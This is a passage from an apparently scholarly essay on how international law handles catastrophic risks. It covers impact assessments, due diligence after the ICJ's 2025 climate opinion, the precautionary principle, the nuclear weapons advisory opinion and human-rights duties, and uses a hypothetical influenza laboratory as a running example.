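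On what an assessment must contain, the Court was much less demanding. It left the content to each state's own law or permit process, with regard to the size of the project and its likely effects. The state must finish the assessment before the project begins and must then monitor the effects for as long as necessary. Argentina argued that Uruguay should have consulted the people living along the river, but the Court found no such duty in the documents Argentina cited. (It also found that Uruguay had in fact consulted them.)

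The two sides disagreed about how the river carries pollution. Argentina used a three-dimensional model and about a year of sonar readings, while the mill's owner had used a two-dimensional model. The Court decided that nobody had shown that the mill's discharges exceeded the joint commission's limits, and it saw no need to examine which approach was scientifically better. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, partly because they thought the Court should have used its power to appoint experts.

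Comparing discharges with agreed limits works for judging a pulp mill, because the mill pollutes a little every day and anyone can take samples. It would be of little use for the influenza laboratory, which might have a perfect record until the day it caused a pandemic. A dispute over that kind of danger would mostly be about the quality of the modelling.

The judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but by eleven votes to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. In 2006, Argentina had asked for an interim order to stop the work. Uruguay answered that it was building at its own risk and might have to take the mill down if it lost, and the Court refused the order. Four years later, the Court also refused Argentina's request to have the mill dismantled, because Uruguay would have been free to build without Argentina's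 consent once the negotiation period had expired. Argentina's only remedy was the formal declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongfully.

Uruguay had a binding procedural duty but faced almost no consequences for breaking it. The result might have been different if Argentina had proved serious pollution.

Townley cites two later rulings that confirm the duty to assess. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied it to mining beyond national waters. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached the duty by building a road along the San Juan River, on the border with Nicaragua, without an assessment. The court also accepted that Nicaragua didn't need a full assessment for dredging the river, because Nicaragua's preliminary study had not shown a risk of significant harm across the border. The first step in deciding whether a full assessment is needed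 is therefore a preliminary study by the government that wants the project.

### Two treaties that ask for more

The Espoo Convention supplies much of the detail that the ICJ left out. It requires the assessment to describe alternatives, including doing nothing, and to set out its methods, assumptions and gaps in knowledge. Its inquiry procedure also allows outsiders to contradict a government. In 2006 an inquiry commission concluded that a canal through the Danube delta was likely to have significant effects in Romania, although Ukraine, which was building the canal, had disputed this.

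The convention is weaker on new technologies because its duties depend on a list of projects. The list includes refineries, power stations and nuclear fuel plants but not pathogen laboratories, so a neighbouring state would first have to persuade the home state to treat a laboratory as if it were listed. The convention also allows governments to withhold information to protect commercial secrets or national security.

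The High Seas Treaty deals better with gaps in knowledge. According to SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment programme, states must screen a planned activity if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood", even if nobody has identified a specific danger. If this short preliminary check gives reasonable grounds to expect serious pollution or other significant harm to the ocean, a full assessment follows. This could matter for projects that remove carbon dioxide at sea, which National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) mentions among the new activities on the high seas. The article also notes that assessments must be public.

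The state that controls the activity still decides whether to authorise it, but the treaty lets it do so only if it has determined that it has made all reasonable efforts to avoid significant harm to the marine environment. Although the state judges its own efforts, this requirement is closer to a duty to stop than anything in the Pulp Mills judgment.

The High Seas Treaty has required companies from member states to carry out these assessments since it took effect on 17 January 2026, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* The detailed standards are still missing. Eco News' *The High Seas Treaty reaches more than 100 parties* (2026) reports that the treaty reached 100 parties in September 2026 and that members will hold their first conference in January 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified it. In January 2026, the United States adopted a rule to speed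 up permits for seabed mining beyond its own waters, according to the National Law Review.

### When the cautious state has to do the work

Trade law reverses the usual arrangement by making the government that wants to keep a danger out do the assessment. The WTO's sanitary agreement requires this to stop governments from using health as an excuse to protect their own farmers.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It held that a risk assessment need not express the risk as a number or show that it reaches any minimum size, but that the risk must be more than the theoretical doubt that always remains because science cannot prove anything completely safe. The ban failed because no adequate assessment supported it.

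International trade law is fairly favourable to a government worried about unlikely disasters. The government can aim for zero risk if it has evidence that the risk is real. If the evidence is insufficient, it can restrict imports provisionally, but it must then look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

The Cartagena Protocol gives importing states more freedom, because a government may refuse a modified organism even when scientists are uncertain about the harm. Under the protocol, assessors should not treat a lack of knowledge as evidence that a risk is high, low or acceptable. This is a sensible rule for any new technology. It would not help the neighbour of the influenza laboratory, however, because both agreements let a country control its imports, and an escaped virus would cross the border without being imported.

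### New weapons and new outbreaks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, for instance because nobody could aim it at soldiers without also hitting civilians. The rule covers some of the most dangerous technology, but outsiders see very little of how states apply it. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Britain and France joined on the understanding that the protocol's new rules do not cover nuclear weapons.

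The review covers whether the weapon is lawful when armed forces use it as intended. It does not require an estimate of how likely the weapon is to start a war by accident or fall into the wrong hands. A missile could pass easily even if it made false alarms more dangerous by leaving the other side very little time to respond. No state has to publish its reviews or show them to another government. Some secrecy is justified because a review might reveal how to defeat the weapon, but other states cannot even tell whether a review took place.

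The International Health Regulations are more open to outside checks. When national authorities detect an unusual health event, they work through four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. For some diseases, including smallpox, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype, a single case is alarming enough to require notification.

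WHO does not have to wait for the government. It can use reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, and its Director-General can declare an international emergency even if the country objects. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day. The regulations work quickly by the standards of international law, but an event has to trigger them. If the influenza virus escaped, WHO could use them to alert the world to the first patients, but they would not have required anyone to assess the experiment beforehand.

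### The collider lawsuits

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, owns the Large Hadron Collider, an underground machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energies. Before the collider started, critics claimed that it might destroy the Earth, and some of them went to court.

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii. They alleged that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the planet, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. They relied on the American law on impact assessment and on the precautionary principle, and asked the court to halt American participation until there was better evidence of safety.

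The court dismissed the case that September because the American law applied only to major federal actions, and the United States had helped to pay for the collider but did not control it. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on a different ground, also without deciding whether the collider was safe. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue, and that the lack of an American impact study could not be the cause if a European machine destroyed the Earth.

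European courts also rejected such challenges. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused another group's request for an order to delay the collider's start. In February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to use its influence in CERN to stop the experiments. The judges said that she had to explain coherently how the harm might happen, however large the alleged damage, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

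The German ruling's demand for a plausible mechanism is compatible with the International Law Commission's definition, under which even a low probability of a disastrous outcome can count as a risk. An unlikely harm can still have a plausible mechanism. Without some such requirement, anyone could stop any project by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

The physicists also had a good answer. Cosmic rays with energies at least as high as the collider's have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and those bodies still exist. Critics replied that particles created by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, while a slow black hole from the collider might stay inside it. Physicists then pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles and have also survived.

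Still, CERN appeared to be judging its own safety, because four of the five physicists who wrote its 2008 safety report worked there, although a panel of outside scientists reviewed it. Wilson uses the lawsuits to illustrate how hard it is for courts to deal with remote scientific risks, and the conflict of interest when scientists regulate themselves. The critics had no better route under international law, since they could not go to the ICJ themselves and no government took up their cause.

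### Testing the assessment instead of the risk

Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, draws a lesson from the collider dispute that holds even if the collider was safe. A judge deciding whether a black hole could form faces science that only a small community understands, and most people who could advise the judge belong to that community. There may also be no meaningful probability of disaster to weigh against the experiment's benefits.

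He proposes examining whether the risk assessment is reliable, without trying to settle the probability or choose between rival theories. Reviewers would check whether the scientists and their organisation had an interest in the answer, believed it too easily or neglected warnings. They would also check whether the work contains errors or relies on a theory that is still incomplete. A bad review would not automatically ban the project. Arvidsson considers courts, a new international agency and an existing international organisation as possible reviewers.

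A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" refer to the assessment. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if this report contained one. The second part is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the reported figure. When a reported risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the report can matter more than the figure it gives.

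For the influenza laboratory, reviewers could check whether the estimate of the risk of a leak used records of real accidents, whether the people who made it depended on the project's funding, and whether anyone outside the laboratory had repeated the calculation. A competent panel could do much of this without knowing how to engineer a virus.

Trade law already has something similar to Arvidsson's idea. In 2008, in a later round of the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body said that a WTO panel should check whether a government's risk assessment has respectable scientific support and coherent reasoning, not decide whether the assessment is correct. Judges without scientific training can apply such a test, at least with experts to help them.

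The proposal leaves reviewers with a hard decision about how much unreliability is too much, because knowledge is incomplete in all frontier research. They probably could not make that decision without considering how bad the outcome might be and, at least roughly, how likely it is. The proposal is more useful for sending a poor assessment back for more work before the project starts than for deciding what to do when a good assessment still finds a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster.

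### One project at a time

An assessment may be useful even if it cannot stop a project. It gives a neighbouring state time to prepare hospitals or stockpile drugs, and may lead the operator to add a safeguard that nobody had thought of. It also creates a record, so the government cannot plausibly say afterwards that the danger was unforeseeable, which should help any later claim that it failed to take due care. These benefits depend on someone outside the project seeing the assessment, so secrecy does more damage than the lack of a veto.

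Better and more open assessments would still miss risks that build up across many projects. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophic leak, each government might reasonably approve its own laboratory. Together, the laboratories would have about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and about a 39% chance over 50 years. No single assessment would include these figures unless assessors were required to count the other laboratories.

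A 2003 protocol to the Espoo Convention requires governments to assess certain official plans and programmes as a whole. But it exempts plans whose sole purpose is national defence, so it does not require a government to assess a plan to expand its nuclear arsenal.

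## What must a state do about a grave risk when no treaty covers it?

Even if a state has joined no treaty on a danger, customary international law requires it to take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states or to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. This duty would apply to the private influenza laboratory even if its home state had joined no biosafety agreement. Courts developed this duty in disputes over fumes, mines and a river, and until recently it was unclear whether it also covered a danger that every country helps to create.

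### From a smelter to the climate

Lawyers usually trace the duty to a case about a smelter at Trail, in western Canada. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, records that sulphur dioxide from the smelter damaged trees, soil and crops across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to set up a tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule, as UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reproduces it, applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

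In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

Both rulings came after the damage, but later decisions put more weight on prevention. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said the duty also protects the environment of areas beyond national control. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, it said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

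The largest extension came with climate change. Law students from several Pacific islands started a campaign to bring the subject to the Court, and the government of Vanuatu took it up (Internazionale, *Obbligati ad agire*, 2026). In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The American Society of International Law counts only four earlier unanimous advisory opinions in nearly 80 years.

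Some governments had told the Court that the duty to prevent harm applied to direct cross-border damage, like the fumes from Trail, not to a global process with countless causes. The Court disagreed, relying on its 1996 statement about areas beyond national control. It also rejected the argument that the climate treaties replace the general rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) attributes that argument to some high-emitting countries.

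A government therefore cannot escape the duty by leaving the climate treaties. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but customary law still binds it. According to the Court, a state outside the treaties may be able to satisfy custom by cooperating as fully as a member would. If it does not cooperate this way, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies are lawful.

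### What due diligence requires

The duty to prevent harm requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm as far as possible. This standard, called due diligence, does not require the state to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. If the influenza virus escaped, the home state might have met its duty if it had licensed the laboratory strictly and inspected it regularly, but probably not if nobody had ever inspected it.

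The Court described due diligence as requiring a state to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies. The state must actively seek the scientific information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm could be. It must assess risks, and sometimes notify and consult other states. It must also take account of current international standards, including some non-binding ones, which gives soft law an indirect legal effect. A guideline on laboratory safety may not bind a government, but a judge could still use it as evidence of what a careful government would have done.

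The standard becomes stricter as harm becomes more likely or more serious, when scientific agreement is strong, and as new knowledge emerges. States must use readily available technology to deal with a risk. The Court expects more from states with more money and expertise. A poor state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm, but limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt it from the standard altogether. This leniency is reasonable for greenhouse gases, because the poorest countries emit little, but it is more worrying for pathogens, because a virus from a badly funded laboratory could spread as far as one from a rich country's laboratory.

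The Court called the standard required for climate change "stringent", partly because the science is no longer in dispute. The same strictness therefore does not automatically apply to a danger that experts still argue about. Like the International Law Commission in 2001, the Court combined probability and severity but gave no formula for weighing them. It said the care a state owes depends on the circumstances.

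It is also uncertain whether a state can breach the duty before anyone suffers harm. The Court said in 2025 that responsibility does not require damage, and gave failure to regulate emissions as an example of a wrongful act. But greenhouse gases were already causing damage. The Court took its account of due diligence from its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, where it held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

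Claims based on procedural duties are more likely to succeed. Costa Rica breached its duty to assess the risks of its riverside road even though Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused significant harm. The influenza laboratory's neighbour would therefore have a fairly strong case if the government had licensed the work without any assessment. Its case would be less certain if the government had assessed the work properly but then inspected it badly.

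### When everyone contributes to the harm

The climate opinion partly answers Sayapin's complaint that international law is designed for an identifiable wrongdoer and a traceable injury. No single power station causes a flood, and emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. The Court said the wrong is a state's failure to take proper care, which could include subsidising fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or failing to limit private companies' emissions. As with the seized embassy, the state is responsible for its own failure rather than for private conduct.

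A state also cannot defend itself by pointing out that others did the same. Scientists can estimate each country's total contribution, and an injured state may bring a claim against any state whose wrongful conduct contributed to the damage, without having to sue them all. Winning compensation is much harder, because the injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own loss. Some governments wanted the Court to presume this link, and others called it impossible to prove. The Court rejected both positions and left the question to be decided case by case.

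A simple example shows how quickly a claim could shrink. Suppose that a flood causes $1 billion of damage and that warming has doubled its yearly probability from 1% to 2%. One could then attribute half of the damage to warming. The state being sued produced 5% of the emissions responsible, and a fifth of its emissions exceeded what due diligence would have allowed:

- Damage attributable to warming: $1 billion × 1/2 = $500 million
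- That state's share: $500 million × 5% = $25 million
- Share due to its breach: $25 million × 1/5 = $5 million

The Court did not adopt this method or any other, and lawyers would dispute every figure. But it said that a court may exceptionally award a lump sum on grounds of fairness when the exact extent of the damage is uncertain.

The reasoning about combined causes also matters for other catastrophic risks. According to the Court, states must assess the combined effects of activities under their jurisdiction, even if each would be insignificant alone. For example, a government that approved 100 laboratories one by one, each with a small chance of causing a pandemic, would find it harder to claim that it had taken due care if it never considered their total risk. But governments could still struggle to obtain information about laboratories in other countries.

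### Who may complain

In an ordinary dispute, only the injured state can bring a claim. The Court described the duty to protect the climate as an obligation *erga omnes*, which means that each state owes it to the international community as a whole. Any state, even one that has suffered no special damage, may therefore object to a breach. An uninjured state can demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach and pay those who were injured, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

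This rule is useful for catastrophic risks because the country that notices a danger may not be the most exposed one. However, the Court cannot hear a case against the state behind a reckless project unless that state has consented to its jurisdiction, no matter how many other states have the right to complain. In 1995, the Court refused to decide a dispute over East Timor partly because an obligation *erga omnes* does not remove the need for consent.

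### What governments have done with the opinion

Diplomats have struggled to use the opinion. At the UN climate talks in Belém in late 2025, Saudi Arabia called mentioning it in the final texts a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. National judges have been more receptive. Internazionale gives the example of a ruling that cited the Court's conclusions and found that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean.

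On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the opinion. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran voted against it (allAfrica, 2026), as did Israel, Belarus, Yemen and Liberia. Nigeria, India, Qatar and Turkey were among those that abstained. The United States had urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft. According to The Nation Thailand's *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling*, the US deputy ambassador objected to "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels and saw no basis for asking the UN Secretary-General for a further report.

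The resolution is not binding, but it may strengthen the case that the duty is customary law. The International Court of Justice (1996) explained that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states accept as law, depending on their content and on how states voted. Only eight states opposed this one. The United States would also be late in claiming that it had persistently objected to the duty itself, since it was the country that complained about the smelter at Trail. The eight opponents, which include the largest historical emitter and two of the largest oil producers, can more plausibly dispute what the duty requires of them.

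The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will be a reference point for future climate litigation. For now, the resolution will probably have most of its effect in national courts, where a citizen can sue a government without waiting for another state to do so.

### How much precaution does the law require?

Due diligence is easiest to apply when scientists agree about a danger. The precautionary principle concerns what governments should do before scientists agree. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

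On a weak reading of the principle, a government may not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it may still decline to act for another reason, such as cost. On a strong reading, uncertainty can itself oblige a government to act, perhaps by stopping an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to the strong reading in stating that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood".

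Suppose virologists disagree about whether the altered influenza virus could spread between people. Under the weak reading, the home state could not cite their disagreement as a reason not to require better air filters, while under the strong reading it might have to stop the experiment.

The strongest support for treating precaution as law comes from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In 2011 its seabed chamber said that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, so a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In 2024 the full tribunal said that states must apply precaution to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention the precautionary principle, but the tribunal found it implicit in the convention's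 definition of pollution, which includes likely as well as actual harm.

WTO adjudicators, by contrast, have not recognised precaution as customary law. In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, European governments argued that it was a customary rule or at least a general principle. The Appellate Body replied in 1998 that its status was "less than clear" and that it would be imprudent to decide the question. Whatever its status, the principle could not override the explicit requirement in the WTO's sanitary agreement that a government assess the risk. In 2006, a WTO panel also declined to decide, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina over European delays in approving genetically modified crops. It observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law.

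The two lines of cases conflict less than they seem to. The Europeans wanted precaution to excuse them from an express treaty requirement. The law of the sea tribunal used it to decide how careful a state must be under a duty that already existed, which is a much smaller step. The 2006 panel's observation also predates the tribunal's opinions. In the climate case the ICJ agreed with the 2011 chamber, but it listed precaution separately from the customary duties, among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules.

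International courts have gone slightly beyond the weak reading of precaution. A government that ignores a credible warning can breach its duty of care even if the science is unsettled. But the courts have not held that uncertainty alone requires a ban, or that whoever wants to do something new must first prove it safe. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ rejected Argentina's argument that precaution put the burden of proof on Uruguay.

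*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is already a general principle of international law and obliges states to act against possible threats to human existence, including from AI. It acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. Gillroy (2025), in *Philosophy*, argues that governments have put precaution into treaties without giving it any authority above the state, and that it has had little effect on environmental risk. He would make it a peremptory norm, founded on the intrinsic value of humanity. But a norm becomes peremptory only if a very large majority of states accept it as such, and judges are not yet sure that precaution is even an ordinary rule of customary law.

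### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak reading as sensible but not very informative. He argues that the strong reading gives no guidance, because if a possible harm is enough to forbid a choice, the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Banning a genetically modified crop might prevent ecological damage but leave people hungry, and giving up nuclear power might prevent an accident but lead to more coal burning. In his view, people think the strong reading gives an answer only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook others. For example, they tend to fear a new technology more than the familiar harms it might reduce.

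This is a serious problem for the influenza experiment. The experiment might start a pandemic, but stopping it might prevent scientists from recognising a dangerous natural mutation or preparing a vaccine, and a natural pandemic could kill just as many people.

One reply is to limit precaution to the worst harms. Sunstein himself supports precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. He also sees a reason to pay something to avoid irreversible harm, because doing so keeps options open while people learn more. For example, a government that delays releasing a self-spreading genetic change can still release it later, but it may never be able to recall one it has already released.

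The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would have decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option would secure, and could not accept some outcomes of the other options. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic, which would exclude most invented disasters.

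These limits answer Sunstein when the risk of catastrophe lies mainly on one side of the decision, but they don't help much when it lies on both, as it may with the influenza research. If a leak and a natural outbreak that no one had prepared for could each kill 100 million people, maximin would produce a tie, and the government would have to estimate probabilities after all.

The principle is more helpful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to permit or ban an activity. If the laboratory considers adding a second air filter, buying it unnecessarily would at worst waste some money, while leaving it out could at worst lead to a pandemic. Rio's wording about "cost-effective measures" suits such decisions, but it is less useful for deciding whether the experiment's possible contribution to a vaccine justifies any risk of a leak.

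### The question that the judges could not answer

The hardest test of general principles came in the 1990s, when two UN bodies asked the ICJ about nuclear weapons. The Court rejected the World Health Organization's request for lack of jurisdiction but accepted the General Assembly's, which asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Assembly's request was controversial, and had passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions.

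The judges first looked for a treaty that banned nuclear weapons outright. Some governments argued that the old bans on poison and poisonous gas covered them, but the Court found that states had always applied those bans to weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons covered only those weapons. Other treaties restricted the possession, testing or placement of nuclear weapons. The Court thought these might foreshadow a future ban, but it would not treat them as one. Nuclear powers had promised not to use the weapons in certain regions, but they had reserved the right to do so in some circumstances, and no treaty partner had objected.

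Customary law was no clearer, because states were too deeply divided for the Court to say that it banned nuclear weapons. Nobody had used one in war since 1945, and opponents took this as proof that states considered such use unlawful. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify use had fortunately never arisen, and they pointed to deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Many Assembly resolutions had called nuclear weapons illegal, but several had passed with large numbers of votes against or abstentions.

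The judges voted on each part of their answer separately. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of the opinion, gives the results:

| Finding | Vote |
| --- | --- |
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule bans it comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
| It is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
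| It should also comply with the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| It would generally break that law, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence | 7 to 7, with the President's casting vote |
| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the negotiations | Unanimous |

The lack of authorisation made no difference, because states may use any weapon that no rule forbids. But under the existing law of armed conflict, armed forces may never target civilians, so they may not use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. They also may not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. Most of the judges considered it very difficult to use nuclear weapons within these limits.

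The Court also cited the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In its modern form, the clause keeps civilians and soldiers under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations that no treaty covers. The Court called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. A government therefore cannot argue that a weapon is lawful merely because it is too new to appear in any treaty.

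Governments disagreed in the proceedings about how much more the clause does. Britain argued that the clause creates no ban by itself, so opponents still had to find a customary rule against nuclear weapons. Russia suggested that later treaties had made the clause obsolete. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, and Judge Shahabuddeen came close to this view in his dissent. The Court did not adopt the broadest reading or use the clause to fill the gap it had found in the law on nuclear weapons.

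The exception for extreme self-defence applies where "the very survival of a State would be at stake". This is a large exception, since most plans for nuclear war involve a situation like that. Although the vote was equal, at least ten of the fourteen judges considered nuclear weapons generally unlawful. Three of the seven who opposed the paragraph, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, thought it allowed too much, and had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive ban. Judge Higgins objected for a different reason, arguing that a court should not answer a legal question by saying that it cannot decide.

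Every judge supported the disarmament duty, but enforcing it proved difficult. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a way that allowed cases against them to begin. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges tied again in the British case, 8 to 8, and the President cast the deciding vote.

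The ICJ applied a general duty in the climate case, though it had never ruled on the problem before, but would not derive a complete ban from general principles in the nuclear case. It probably ruled differently mainly because of what states had already said and done. By 2025, governments had spent more than 30 years making treaties that recognised climate change as a common concern, and most accepted that the duty to prevent harm applied to it. By 1996, several powerful states had spent decades openly defending their right to use nuclear weapons. General duties can cover a new danger on which states have taken no firm position, but they are much weaker against a practice that powerful states have deliberately kept lawful.

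### What the laboratory's neighbour could demand

The influenza laboratory is one of the easier cases, because no government claims a right to let viruses escape. The neighbour would first have to show that the duty covers human disease, since the climate opinion concerned harm to the environment. It has good arguments for this. The Corfu Channel principle protects other states' rights in general, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover harm to people, and the ICJ has described the environment as including human health.

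If that argument succeeded, the home state would need a working system of permits and inspections, even though it had never agreed to one by treaty. It would have to assess the danger and consult the countries at risk, and it could not dismiss credible warnings just because scientists disagreed. It would also have to keep up with improvements in containment methods.

But these cases don't specify how many containment barriers the home state must require, or whether a 1-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is too high for research that might save lives. A judge could conclude that a laboratory with no inspections was plainly careless, but would have little basis for deciding which of two respectable-looking systems was safer. The neighbour would therefore want a treaty with specific standards and inspectors, and the duty to cooperate gives it only limited help in getting one. The ICJ said that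 states must try in good faith to achieve collective action on the climate, but that they do not have to conclude treaties. Even if the same duty applied to pathogens, the home state could negotiate seriously for years and still refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

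## Can human rights law require states to reduce the risk of extinction?

States owe the duty to prevent harm only to other states, so the people who live beside the influenza laboratory cannot rely on it against their own government. Human rights law might help them more, because it consists mostly of promises that states have made about how they will treat individuals. In some regions, an individual can take a government to an international court for breaking those promises.

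Vöneky's case for using these promises against existential risk grew out of doubts about the precautionary principle. Voeneky (2015), *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, the outline of a research project, observed that the principle bound states only in certain areas of environmental law. She asked whether the right to life could fill the gap, but left open whether it obliges a government to assess very unlikely dangers. Vöneky (2018), *Regeln für Ungeregeltes?*, a lecture on AI and genome editing, argued that the right does impose this duty.

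### From the right to life to a duty to reduce risk

Her argument starts with law that governments have already accepted. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, protects every human being's right to life. Customary law protects it too, which matters because China signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it.

Under these rules, a state must refrain from killing people and also has a positive obligation (a duty to act) to protect them from others, including private companies based on its territory. Governments can choose among many measures, but Vöneky says those they choose must not be ineffective.

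Extending this duty from concrete dangers to risks is contested. Vöneky argues that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before a state must respond. At a minimum, the state would have to investigate an unlikely event that could kill many people. She cites the German Constitutional Court's ruling on the Large Hadron Collider in support. On her reading, the judges thought the German government had to assess the risk beforehand, and that in this case its assessment was enough.

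Researchers also have a right to freedom of research, which is part of freedom of thought and expression. In 2016 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, told Namibia to let researchers work without government permission. A state that licenses laboratories therefore has to justify doing so. Protecting life is a legitimate reason, but the restriction must be suitable for that purpose, necessary and proportionate. The influenza laboratory's government could probably require a second air filter, but to ban the experiment it would have to explain why filters and inspections were not enough.

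Vöneky prefers this framework to a simple comparison of costs and benefits because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that terrorists will misuse a published result, or the eventual value of basic research. If freedom of research is a right, basic science has some weight even when nobody can predict what it will produce. The two approaches still overlap in practice. She would use estimates where they exist, because a government cannot judge whether a restriction is proportionate without some idea of its costs and benefits.

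The last part of her argument is about legitimacy. Voeneky thinks that binding human rights would undermine some scientists' claim that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". In *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, Voeneky and Neuman explain the standard she uses: rules about risk are legitimate if people can justify them morally and they fit existing international law, so far as that law reflects ethical values. Rules based on rights that most governments have already accepted are more likely to meet this standard than rules based on one philosopher's theory.

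She admits that existing rights provide only general guidance, so she suggests that the UN General Assembly adopt a non-binding declaration with more detail. She offers four principles for discussion:

- Whoever funds very risky research should have to show that its advantages exceed its disadvantages.
- States may have to ban research that could cause a catastrophe and has no prospect of a concrete benefit.
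- If a technology puts humanity at risk, humanity should share in its benefits.
- If both the chance of disaster and the chance of great benefits are unknown, a state may leave the decision to its democratic process.

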